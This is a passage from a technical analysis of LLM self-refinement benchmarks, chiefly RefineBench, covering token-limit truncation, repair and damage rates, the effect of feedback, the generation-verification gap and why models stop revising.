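| High | 7,133 | 66.3 |

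Going from medium to high made the reports about a third longer and raised the score by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a longer report can cover more. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a gain as large as Claude's, although a small effect could raise the Pass score a lot if many essays were one item short of passing.

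### Answers cut off by the token limit

RefineBench limits each response to 10,000 tokens. This limit can include a reasoning model's hidden reasoning, so a model that reasons for too long may give an incomplete answer or none.

GPT-5's scores suggest that this happened often. At turn 1 it had a Pass score of 27.5 and an Acc of 53.4. Each complete answer counts as 100 towards Acc, so complete answers contributed 27.5 of the 53.4 points. The other 25.9 points came from the 72.5% of answers that were incomplete, so these satisfied about 36% of their items on average. The same calculation gives 56% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's non-empty incomplete answers were as good as Gemini's incomplete answers, about 30% of all GPT-5's first answers would have to be empty to lower the average to 36%.

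In guided refinement, GPT-5 reached a Pass score of 79.0 and an Acc of 81.1 by turn 5, after four prompts that listed the items it had failed. The 21% of its answers that still failed satisfied only about 10% of their items, compared with 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of GPT-5's failures may have been responses that were cut off before the answer began, since it seems unlikely that such a strong model would ignore nearly every item on a list.

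In Wang and colleagues' tests, which had a limit of 64,000 tokens, GPT-5 averaged 9,911 output tokens per report at medium reasoning effort, the same setting as on RefineBench. The reports averaged only 5,388 characters, so most of the tokens must have gone on reasoning. RefineBench questions may need fewer tokens, because Wang and colleagues' tasks involved source documents and long reports. But on similar tasks, RefineBench's 10,000-token limit would have cut off many responses, since the average was so close to it.

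If GPT-5 often reached the output limit before finishing its first answer, the second turn gave it another chance to finish. Long calculations probably use more of the limit than essays do, so the benefit would be concentrated in mathematics and statistics. This could explain why GPT-5 gained there while the other two models gained little. This explanation is an inference from the scores, because nobody has published how many answers reached the limit.

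There is also some evidence against this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash used even more tokens than GPT-5 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, averaging 12,030, but its incomplete answers on RefineBench still satisfied 58% of their items, which is a normal share. It may have reasoned more briefly on those questions, or the limit may have worked differently for Google's models. Cut-off answers would also explain only half of the reversal, because they would not explain why GPT-5 failed to improve its legal essays when Claude and Gemini did.

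### Recovered answers and corrected ones

*The Calibration Floor* investigates a closely related problem in single-answer tasks. It divides the change in accuracy after revision into parts:

Total change = corrected content + recovered answers − lost answers

"Corrected content" is the net effect of revision on questions where a program could read both the first and final answers. "Recovered answers" are correct final answers to questions where the program could not read the first answer. "Lost answers" are correct, readable first answers followed by revisions that the program could not read.

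On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, revision raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 14.5 points. Of these, 13.8 points came from recovered answers, which the scoring program could not read before revision, and only 0.7 came from corrected content. The model hardly changed any answer that the program could already read.

The wording of the prompts could determine whether revision lowered or raised accuracy. The researchers first used prompts that often led models to run out of tokens during revision, then fixed the prompts and repeated the test. Revision lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU by 5.3 points with the original prompts and raised it by 8.0 points with the fixed ones. Most of the difference came from whether the scoring program could read the answers.

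A model might still correct its reasoning while making its answer readable, so the researchers ran a further test. They kept the text of each first answer and revision, added a short prompt for the final answer, and allowed the model to output only a valid option or number, which made every answer readable. Among the eight combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the estimate of corrected content. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The researchers can't say whether the remaining 5.3 points came from real corrections or from the extra prompt.

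The same pattern appeared in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU with no net change in content. This part of the study was exploratory, and the program could read both answers on only about half of those questions. Some results went the other way, such as Qwen3.5-4B's small but real improvement of 3.0 points in content on short trivia questions.

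None of this shows that the law gains come from the same kind of error. RefineBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade the whole response, so an unusual answer format matters less. But an unfinished response loses marks under either scoring method, and the model could then complete it in the next turn. Claude Opus 4.1's overall Acc rose by only 0.3 points, so there is no sign that it completed many unfinished answers this way. The problem seems more relevant to GPT-5's gain in mathematics than to Claude's gain in law.

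### What a better test would need

A better test would need more law essays. If about a fifth of them changed between complete and incomplete, as in the example with 20 completed and nine spoiled, researchers would need roughly 350 law essays to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.6-point difference between law and other fields. That is about two and a half times as many as RefineBench has. They should also run each model several times, publish how many answers were completed and spoiled, and report an error interval for the difference between fields.

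The token limit should be high enough for models to finish their answers, and researchers should report how many answers reached the limit at each turn. *The Calibration Floor* recommends reporting how many first and revised answers are readable before claiming any effect of revision. For essays, researchers could likewise report the gain separately for questions where the model finished its first response. They could also let models that ran out of tokens finish their first answer before asking for a revision.

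Acc for each field would show whether the average essay improved or a few strong essays gained their last missing item. The message at each turn should tell the model to write its full answer, so that the evaluator never marks a partial one.

Lawyers should mark a sample of first and final essays without knowing which is which, using the same checklists as GPT-4.1. If they found the same gain, it would be unlikely to come from GPT-4.1's scoring. They should also look for new legal errors, because a checklist built from the points in a good answer may have no item that covers false statements.

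## How corrections and new errors add up to a gain or a loss

The same repair and damage rates can produce a large gain in one field and a loss in another, because the number of answers repaired or damaged also depends on how many were right at first.

### The gain from one revision

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before revision, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate. Revision can repair only wrong answers, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, and can spoil only right ones. So:

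gain = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

The formula only counts changes, so it holds for any test that scores the same answers by the same rule before and after revision. "Right" can mean a correct number, a completed checklist or a single satisfied item. The formula also applies to the first and last answers of a longer process, whatever happened in between.

Revision helps when (1 − *p*) × *r* is larger than *p* × *d*, which is the same as:

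*r* / *d* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

A model that starts with a score of 50% improves if its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is higher than its damage rate (the share of right answers it spoils). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate at a starting score of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

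The table shows the effect of the starting score when the repair rate is 20% and the damage rate is 5%.

| Starting score | Points from repairs | Points lost to damage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.0 | 1.5 | +12.5 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 3.0 | +5.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 |

The rates of corrections and new errors may change with a model's starting score. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which more accurate models correct a smaller share of their mistakes.

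When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems, it got 191 right at first and 183 right after one revision. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so Reitich calculates that GPT-4 repaired between zero and nine wrong answers and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. Its damage rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its repair rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. In a second test, the researchers used the answer key to keep GPT-4 from revising right answers. Its score rose to 195, so it repaired four of the nine wrong answers in that test.

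### Why a low starting score is not enough

A model with many wrong answers has more to correct, but it will still lose accuracy if it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, so we can calculate the rates of corrections and new errors.

| Model and task | Starting score | Repair rate | Damage rate | Gain |
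|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large, multiple-choice reasoning | 27.8% | 12% | 35% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice reasoning | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most on the task where its initial score was highest. It changed none of its correct puzzle solutions to wrong ones, perhaps because a model can check a proposed solution against each condition. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.1 corrected almost the same share of their mistakes. DeepSeek's score rose and Mistral's fell because Mistral replaced correct answers with wrong ones about four times as often.

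The last row shows why a gain can be poor evidence of careful correction. Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose even though it abandoned 77% of its right answers, because few of its first answers were right. After revision, it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had first answered incorrectly, so revision seems to have worked largely like a second guess.

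Each rate also combines two steps. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the repair rate as the share of wrong claims that the system flags, multiplied by the share of flagged wrong claims that it then fixes. If a system flags half its errors and fixes 40% of those, the repair rate is 20%. The damage rate is the share of right claims that the system flags by mistake, multiplied by the share of those that it then makes wrong. In that study, the system received the correct value for each flagged claim. Without that value, a model would almost never be able to correct an error about a fact it had never learned, even if it detected the error.

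### What happened to DeepSeek-R1

Lee and colleagues report corrections and new errors separately for DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller DeepSeek models on RefineBench. They combine all fields, so the figures can't be used to compare law with mathematics.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Turn 1 to turn 2 | Turn 2 to turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Wrong, then right | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 2.6% | 19.1% |
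| Wrong before and after | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Repair rate | 1.4 / 54.7 = 2.6% | 8.1 / 55.9 = 14.5% |
| Damage rate | 2.6 / 45.3 = 5.7% | 19.1 / 44.1 = 43.3% |
| Net change | −1.2 points | −11.0 points |

Lee and colleagues describe these figures as changes in answers or responses, but they seem to be changes in checklist items. They imply that 45.3% of items were right at turn 1, 44.1% at turn 2 and 33.1% at turn 3. Those percentages are close to DeepSeek-R1's Acc scores of 44.8, 44.3 and 33.7 at the same turns, whereas its Pass score never exceeded 8.6. The small differences from Acc could arise because Acc weights every question equally, while a count of items gives more weight to questions with long checklists.

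If the count covers all 9,898 items, DeepSeek-R1 at turn 3 satisfied about 800 items it had previously missed and failed about 1,900 it had previously satisfied. Its repair rate was more than five times as high as at turn 2, but the net result was much worse because its damage rate rose even more.

Pass barely changed at the same turn, so most of the losses must have been in answers that were already incomplete. If every complete answer stayed complete, the incomplete ones lost more than half of the items they had satisfied. Some of these losses may come from partial replies rather than errors in reasoning.

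Lee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 checked its work much less after the first turn and that its reasoning shrank by 69.7% between turns 1 and 2. But the large loss came one turn later, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Repeated revision

If the two rates stay the same at every turn, the formula can predict the result of many revisions. The right answers after a revision are those that survived it plus those it repaired:

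*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p*<sub>old</sub> × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*<sub>old</sub>) × *r*

The score stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − *p*) × *r* = *p* × *d*. Solving for *p* gives the long-run limit:

*L* = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

Each revision multiplies the distance to this limit by 1 − *r* − *d*. After *t* revisions from a starting score *p*<sub>0</sub>, the score is:

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = *L* − (1 − *r* − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> × (*L* − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

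If each revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoils 5% of its right ones (the damage rate), its accuracy moves toward 80%, closing a quarter of the remaining distance each time. A model that starts at 60% reaches 65% after one revision and about 74% after four, the maximum number of revisions in RefineBench. A model that starts at 95% falls to about 85% after four.

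The starting score affects how accuracy changes from round to round, but the limit it approaches depends only on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a model never spoiled a right answer but kept correcting some wrong ones, the limit would be 100%. In the early studies that used an answer key to decide when to stop, the model had no chance to spoil a right answer, so extra rounds could not lower the score.

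*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this result and tested it with eight models on eight datasets, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In each round, the model saw only the question and its latest answer. The researchers estimated the two rates from a single revision, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds. They sampled five responses to each question to steady the averages.

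The predicted and actual curves were close. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it, and the two rates hardly changed between rounds. The researchers also gave this model sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Its accuracy moved towards the same value every time, so revision made the fully correct set worse. This is good evidence for the theory in that setting, although the researchers judged the fit by comparing curves on a chart, and most of the models were small.

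DeepSeek-R1 does not fit the theory. With its correction and new-error rates from turn 2, the share of satisfied items should have fallen from 44.1% to 43.0% at turn 3, but it fell to 33.1%. With its rates from turn 3, the share should have fallen to about 28% at turn 4, but it rose slightly to 34.4%. RefineBench lets a model stop revising, and once many answers are final, both rates fall towards zero.

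The repair rate is also unlikely to stay constant when some mistakes are much easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers and can easily fix ten of them but none of the other 30. If it fixes all ten in the first revision, its repair rate falls from 25% to zero in the second, even though the model hasn't changed. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired programs in response to feedback, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

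The damage rate can change too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over repeated rounds, models became worse at recognising the right answers still under revision, perhaps partly because the easily recognised ones had already left the process.

### Models that almost never spoil a right answer

Liu and Meng (2026) independently derived the same break-even condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. They used a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and its chance of changing depends only on its current state. They tested seven models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA).

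Only models with damage rates below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed the same. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

Liu and Meng then tried to lower the damage rate with a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A damage rate of 2% can't cause a loss of more than two points in one revision, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. But the gain was tiny even with no damage, so GPT-4o-mini must have repaired very few of its mistakes.

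The 0.5% boundary probably doesn't apply to every task, because the repair rate a model needs depends on its starting score. With a damage rate of 0.5%, a model that starts at 95% needs a repair rate above 9.5% to gain, while one that starts at 50% needs a repair rate above only 0.5%. DeepSeek V3.1 gained on the multiple-choice reasoning questions despite a damage rate of 8%, because it started at 39%. Starting scores on RefineBench are even lower when measured by Pass, so a model could spoil a fair number of complete law essays and still gain overall. Different starting scores may also help explain why GPT-5 lost accuracy in Liu and Meng's tests but did well in mathematics and statistics on RefineBench.

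### How equal repair rates can produce different gains

Suppose a model corrects 10% of its incomplete answers in both law and mathematics. The figures below are invented, but the gains follow a pattern similar to that of Claude Opus 4.1.

| Case | Starting score | Repair rate | Damage rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 10% | 8% | +6.4 |
| Mathematics, with a higher starting score | 45% | 10% | 8% | +1.9 |
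| Mathematics, with more damage | 20% | 10% | 30% | +2.0 |

Mathematics gains about two points in both cases, but for different reasons. In the first case, the model has fewer incomplete answers to repair and more complete ones to lose. In the second, it has as much room to improve as in law but replaces more of its good answers with worse ones. Better instructions about when to leave an answer alone might help in the second case, but they would add at most 3.6 points in the first. A lower repair rate could also produce a small gain, so we can't identify the cause from the gain alone.

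Researchers also cannot safely substitute correction and error rates from another field for missing ones. Reitich tested how well average rates predict final accuracy on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, where one model answered again after seeing another's solution. The predictions were within about 0.8 points on a similar mixture of problems. When the test contained only one level, the average prediction error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. If rates vary this much within arithmetic, they could easily differ between a proof and a contract essay.

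The rates also depend on what the model is given while revising. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also received material written by a second model.

The published evidence is thinnest for the comparison that matters most here:

| Field or task | Starting score | Repair and damage rates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, mathematics and science on RefineBench | Not published by field | Not published by field |
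| All RefineBench fields combined | Published for all 34 models | Published only for DeepSeek models |
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | Published | Only a range can be calculated |
| Logic puzzles, hard reasoning and Humanity's Last Exam | Published for five models | Can be calculated for all five |
| GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA | Measured for seven models | Measured for seven models |
| Chemistry and materials | Measured | Measured, but with the correct values supplied |

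Lee and colleagues could fill the first row without a new experiment, provided they kept the evaluator's decisions from each turn.

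## Finding the error, and knowing when to stop

A model may repair few of its mistakes because it doesn't detect them or because it can't fix them. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these causes by varying how much information models received between turns. They conclude that some models can make the necessary changes but don't identify what to change.

### Revising from a list of faults

In guided refinement, RefineBench turns each checklist item that an answer failed into an instruction. For a question about a telescope, "Does the response calculate the collecting area?" would become "The response should calculate the collecting area". The model revises its answer using these instructions and gets a new list at each later turn. The table shows Pass scores.

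| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 2, with list of faults | Turn 5, with list of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | 45.0 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Four revisions without feedback raised Claude's score by 2.1 points, while a single list of faults raised it by 63. Small models benefited much less. A one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0 to only 1.8, presumably because it couldn't carry out the instructions. But larger models did not always score higher. LLaMA-3.1-405B finished below the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 69.7. GPT-5's relatively low final score may reflect the token limit more than an inability to use feedback.

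The paper doesn't break these results down by field, but Claude's overall score lets us calculate a minimum for each one. At turn 5, only 16 of its 1,000 answers were incomplete. Even if all 16 were law essays, Claude would have completed 126 of the 142, or 89%. The same calculation for mathematics and statistics gives a minimum of 97%. Trouble fixing known problems is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude, working on its own, gained more in law than in mathematics, unless the lists supplied much of the solution.

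### Showing the criteria without the verdicts

In another test, the researchers showed two models the whole checklist without telling them which items their answers had failed. The models could still choose to stop. The prompt also told them not to reply to the checklist questions one by one.

| Information between turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pass at turn 5 | LLaMA-3.1-70B, Pass at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
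| None | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| The whole checklist, without verdicts | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| A list of the failed items | 94.7 | 69.7 |

The checklist alone added about 44 points for both models, and the verdicts added roughly another 20. This suggests that the models often couldn't identify what a complete answer should contain, and that even with the checklist they sometimes failed to detect that their own answer fell short. The first problem seems to have been larger. In the bar exam question about the lakefront land, a model told that its essay should discuss whether Belle delayed too long can easily detect that the discussion is missing.

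Gemini also gained more from later turns when it had the checklist. Its score rose 5.1 points between turns 2 and 5, compared with 0.6 without the checklist. LLaMA-3.1-70B peaked at turn 3 and then slipped slightly, so even with a clear standard, not every extra revision helped.

A third test gave models feedback on only half of the checklist. For the 15-item question about Belle, this would mean that the feedback could mention seven items but not the other eight. Models generally dealt with the faults named in the feedback but still struggled with the others. If any feedback simply made models revise more thoroughly, the other items should have improved too.

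### How much the checklist gives away

These tests support the idea that finding faults is the main bottleneck. A serious objection is that the researchers built most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist item can reveal part of the solution as well as the fault.

One ecology question requires picking the three correct combinations from a list of eight, each made up of a type of mimicry or signalling, two species and a trait. A checklist item gives the answer as "1, 4, and 8", so a model that sees the item can copy it. The checklist for the marble question gives away less, but it does include the key insight in the reference solution, that the chance of escape is constant over certain stretches of bins. For a question about who played white in a famous chess game, one item requires only that the response identify the right player, and it doesn't name the player.

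Law may be especially prone to this problem. Much of the work in a bar exam essay is noticing which legal issues the facts raise, and a checklist names those issues. In the question about Belle, the checklist also gives the correct damages of $150,000. A model that writes a good paragraph on a defence after the checklist names it has shown that it knows the law, but not that it would have noticed the missing defence on its own.

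The amount of detail in the feedback matters. When Madaan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 only which of its school mathematics answers were wrong, its score rose by less than five points. The comparison with Claude's 80-point gain is loose because the tasks and models were very different, but a model told only that its answer is wrong must still find the error and work out how to fix it. A useful intermediate test would be to tell the model which paragraph or equation is faulty without giving the correction.

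### When finding the error is not enough

Results outside RefineBench suggest that both steps can fail. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without a user's comment. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the issue 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The large model's success rate without the comment may look so different from the tiny gains on RefineBench because this test measured whether the revision resolved the particular issue the user raised, while Pass requires a complete answer. A model with a 70% chance of resolving each of three independent faults would resolve all three only 34% of the time.

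The small model still failed on almost half of the examples after receiving the comment. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found a similar limit under more favourable conditions. A model attempted a problem, a second model with access to nearly complete correct answers wrote targeted feedback, and the first model tried again. The models consistently failed to make full use of the feedback. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as explanations.

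The same model can detect and correct its errors at very different rates. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the harder problems in a school mathematics collection. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to revise. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. It may have reached some right answers by solving the problem again without identifying the mistake. The detection figures are hard to interpret because the test covered only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

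Li also asked the models to locate their errors, then gave them those locations as hints. Correction rates fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. Li states that the hints hurt all three models, but in the reported results DeepSeek corrected eight of 30 errors with hints and five without. A wrong hint can direct a model's attention to a correct step, so a model may be less likely to fix its answer after locating the error badly than if it hadn't tried to locate it.

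*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) while the models checked an answer and then tried to correct it. The activations were better than a model's stated confidence at predicting which errors it would detect. They also predicted which errors it could fix, which none of the signs visible in its output did. This suggests that some information about whether the model can fix an error is present inside it but doesn't reach its answer.

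### The generation-verification gap

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and revision should help more on those. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap, meaning how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement that a model gets by filtering its own answers:

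gap = average score of the answers it keeps − average score of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges each answer and keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. The researchers also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 20 points out of 60, or a third. If the model's judgements were no better than chance, it would keep right and wrong answers at the same rate and the gap would be zero.

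Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. They expected a large gap on Sudoku, because a solver has to search for numbers that fit while a checker only has to look for repeats. They expected almost none on trivia, because judging an answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it. The table shows their results for the Qwen-2 models on 288 small Sudoku puzzles and 3,610 trivia questions.

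| Size in billions of parameters | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

The trivia prediction held for models of every size, but the Sudoku prediction held only for the largest model, which nearly tripled its accuracy. Smaller models couldn't reliably carry out even the simple check. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so GPT-5 and Claude could benefit in different fields.

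This method selects from many answers, while self-refinement has to produce a better one. A model might recognise that a proof is flawed and still be unable to write a better one, so the gap measures whether a useful signal exists but doesn't show that the model can act on it.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that a gap between giving an answer and checking one can exist for facts, but only after enough exposure to them. They trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. As training progressed, they asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right.

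The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With very little exposure they could do neither, and with enough exposure most could do both, so the gap between the two abilities opened and then closed. Further training on unrelated facts reopened or widened it, because the ability to produce an answer faded faster than the ability to recognise one. After retraining on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as correct too.

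GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They did best on share index prices, which many sources report, less well on basketball scores, and worst on winning lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve its recall or its overall ability to verify.

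The two studies give the model different help, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Davidson and colleagues supply a candidate answer, which is sometimes right. In the trivia test by Song and colleagues, the model has to produce its own candidates, and filtering them can't recover a right answer that isn't among them. Self-refinement is closer to the trivia test.

The basketball figures show why recognising errors may not lead to a gain. Suppose GPT-5.4 checked its own scores, rejected its errors as often as it rejected the researchers' false scores, and replaced every score it rejected. It would reject 88% of its wrong scores, or 44% of all its answers. If one in ten of those replacements were right (an invented figure), it would gain 4.4 points. But it would also reject a fifth of its right scores and lose 10 points, for a net loss of 5.6.

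On RefineBench, Claude and Gemini improved their answers more in law than in mathematics. We would expect the opposite if law rested on recall and mathematics on derivation. A second look should add little to a recalled answer unless the model knows the missing fact but failed to use it, whereas a model can check a derivation by testing each step or putting the solution back into the equation. But neither field fits neatly into one category. A bar exam essay depends on recalled rules, but it also applies them to facts printed in the question, which the model can reread. Checking a long proof can be nearly as hard as writing it, unless a trained verifier or a proof-checking program does the checking.

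### Errors in a model's own text

A model may also be able to find an error but miss it because the text is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement appeared in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

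Tsui measures this blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when a mistake appears to be its own rather than the user's. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

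The likely cause is the training data. Ordinary training examples rarely contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", which are common in the working used to train reasoning models. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with this kind of working, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits their generally better results on RefineBench.

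The 64.5% figure comes from mistakes that the researcher inserted, so it does not show that models could catch two thirds of their real errors if they read them as someone else's. In a separate test on errors that models had made themselves, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% once the errors appeared in a user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The blind spot was about as large in logic and object-tracking tasks (62.8%) as in the main tests, which were mostly mathematical. It may therefore help explain why self-refinement is weak in general, but there is little sign that it causes the differences between fields.

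In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the role labels that mark where each piece of a model's text came from. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they presented the claim in the same words as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

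In a control test, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so drawing attention to the claim doesn't fully explain the effect. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help either.

The best label for arithmetic was usually the memory entry, but for logic puzzles about the order of five things it was the user's message. Chen and colleagues suggest that a claim is easiest to reject when it appears where one like it normally would. But each combination had only 30 problems, and for the two models tested on both kinds of task, the user's message beat the memory entry by only five logic problems. This is a hint that the same revision prompt might suit some fields better than others, but the study didn't include law or essays.

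Relabelling also hardly changed the final answers. The models had often silently worked out the right result and ignored the false claim, so the label mainly affected whether they pointed the claim out. The researchers also knew in advance where the error was, which a user who wants a better contract essay usually doesn't know.

### When models stop

A model must judge its whole answer to decide whether to stop, so a model that overlooks faults in the answer will tend to stop too early. RefineBench's prompt sets a high standard for stopping, but most models stopped around turns 3 to 4 on average, and even the best of them still had incomplete answers to more than two thirds of the questions.

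On one probability question about throwing balls into boxes, DeepSeek-R1 tried several approaches in its first turn. By turn 3 it was mainly checking whether its existing solution was consistent, and it concluded that "no substantive refinements are needed". Across the benchmark, 96% of its checklist results stayed the same between turns 3 and 4, and 99% between turns 4 and 5, although about two thirds of the items were still unsatisfied.

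Across 32 models, those that stopped later tended to have lower Pass scores at turn 5. Lee and colleagues report this as R<sup>2</sup> = −0.477, but a squared number can't be negative, so the figure must be the correlation coefficient, *r*. Squaring it gives about 0.23, so differences in stopping time account for roughly 23% of the variation in scores.

Proprietary reasoning models tended to stop sooner than open-weight ones and also scored higher, probably because they were stronger to begin with. This doesn't mean that stopping earlier would improve a model's answers. To test that, researchers would have to make the same model stop at different turns.

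Whether another revision is worth the risk also depends on which score matters. At turn 5, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Pass score of 20.8, so by the break-even condition, another revision would raise it if the repair rate were more than about a quarter of the damage rate (20.8 ÷ 79.2 = 0.26). Its Acc was 64.8, and another revision would raise that only if the repair rate for individual items were more than 1.8 times the damage rate.

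## Essays and single answers respond differently to revision

RefineBench's law and mathematics questions differ in answer format as well as subject. Lee and colleagues label each question either "free form" or "exact match". The law questions call for essays, while most mathematics questions have a definite result. If Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better at revising essays than calculations, they would improve more in law even if they reasoned equally well in both subjects.

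Subject and form do not overlap completely. Statistics makes up about a third of the combined mathematics and statistics group, and the question with six statements to prove or disprove is labeled free-form. The gain for that group therefore reflects both calculations and long written arguments.

### Missing points and wrong steps

Suppose a law question describes a tenant whose boiler breaks in January. The landlord does nothing, so the tenant moves out and stops paying rent. A model's essay explains the landlord's duty to keep the flat habitable and the damages the tenant could claim, but it doesn't discuss whether the landlord had enough time to make the repair. The model can add a paragraph on this and leave the rest alone. This changes only one checklist item, from "No" to "Yes".

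Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then adds 10% tax, and the customer pays $66. How many dollars did the discount take off? If the original price is *x*, then 0.8 × 1.1 × *x* = 66, so *x* is $75 and the discount is $15. A model that treats the two changes as a single cut of 10% writes 0.9 × *x* = 66, and gets a price of $73.33 and a discount of $14.67. The model can't repair this solution by adding a paragraph, because it has to find the faulty equation, replace it and recalculate everything after it.

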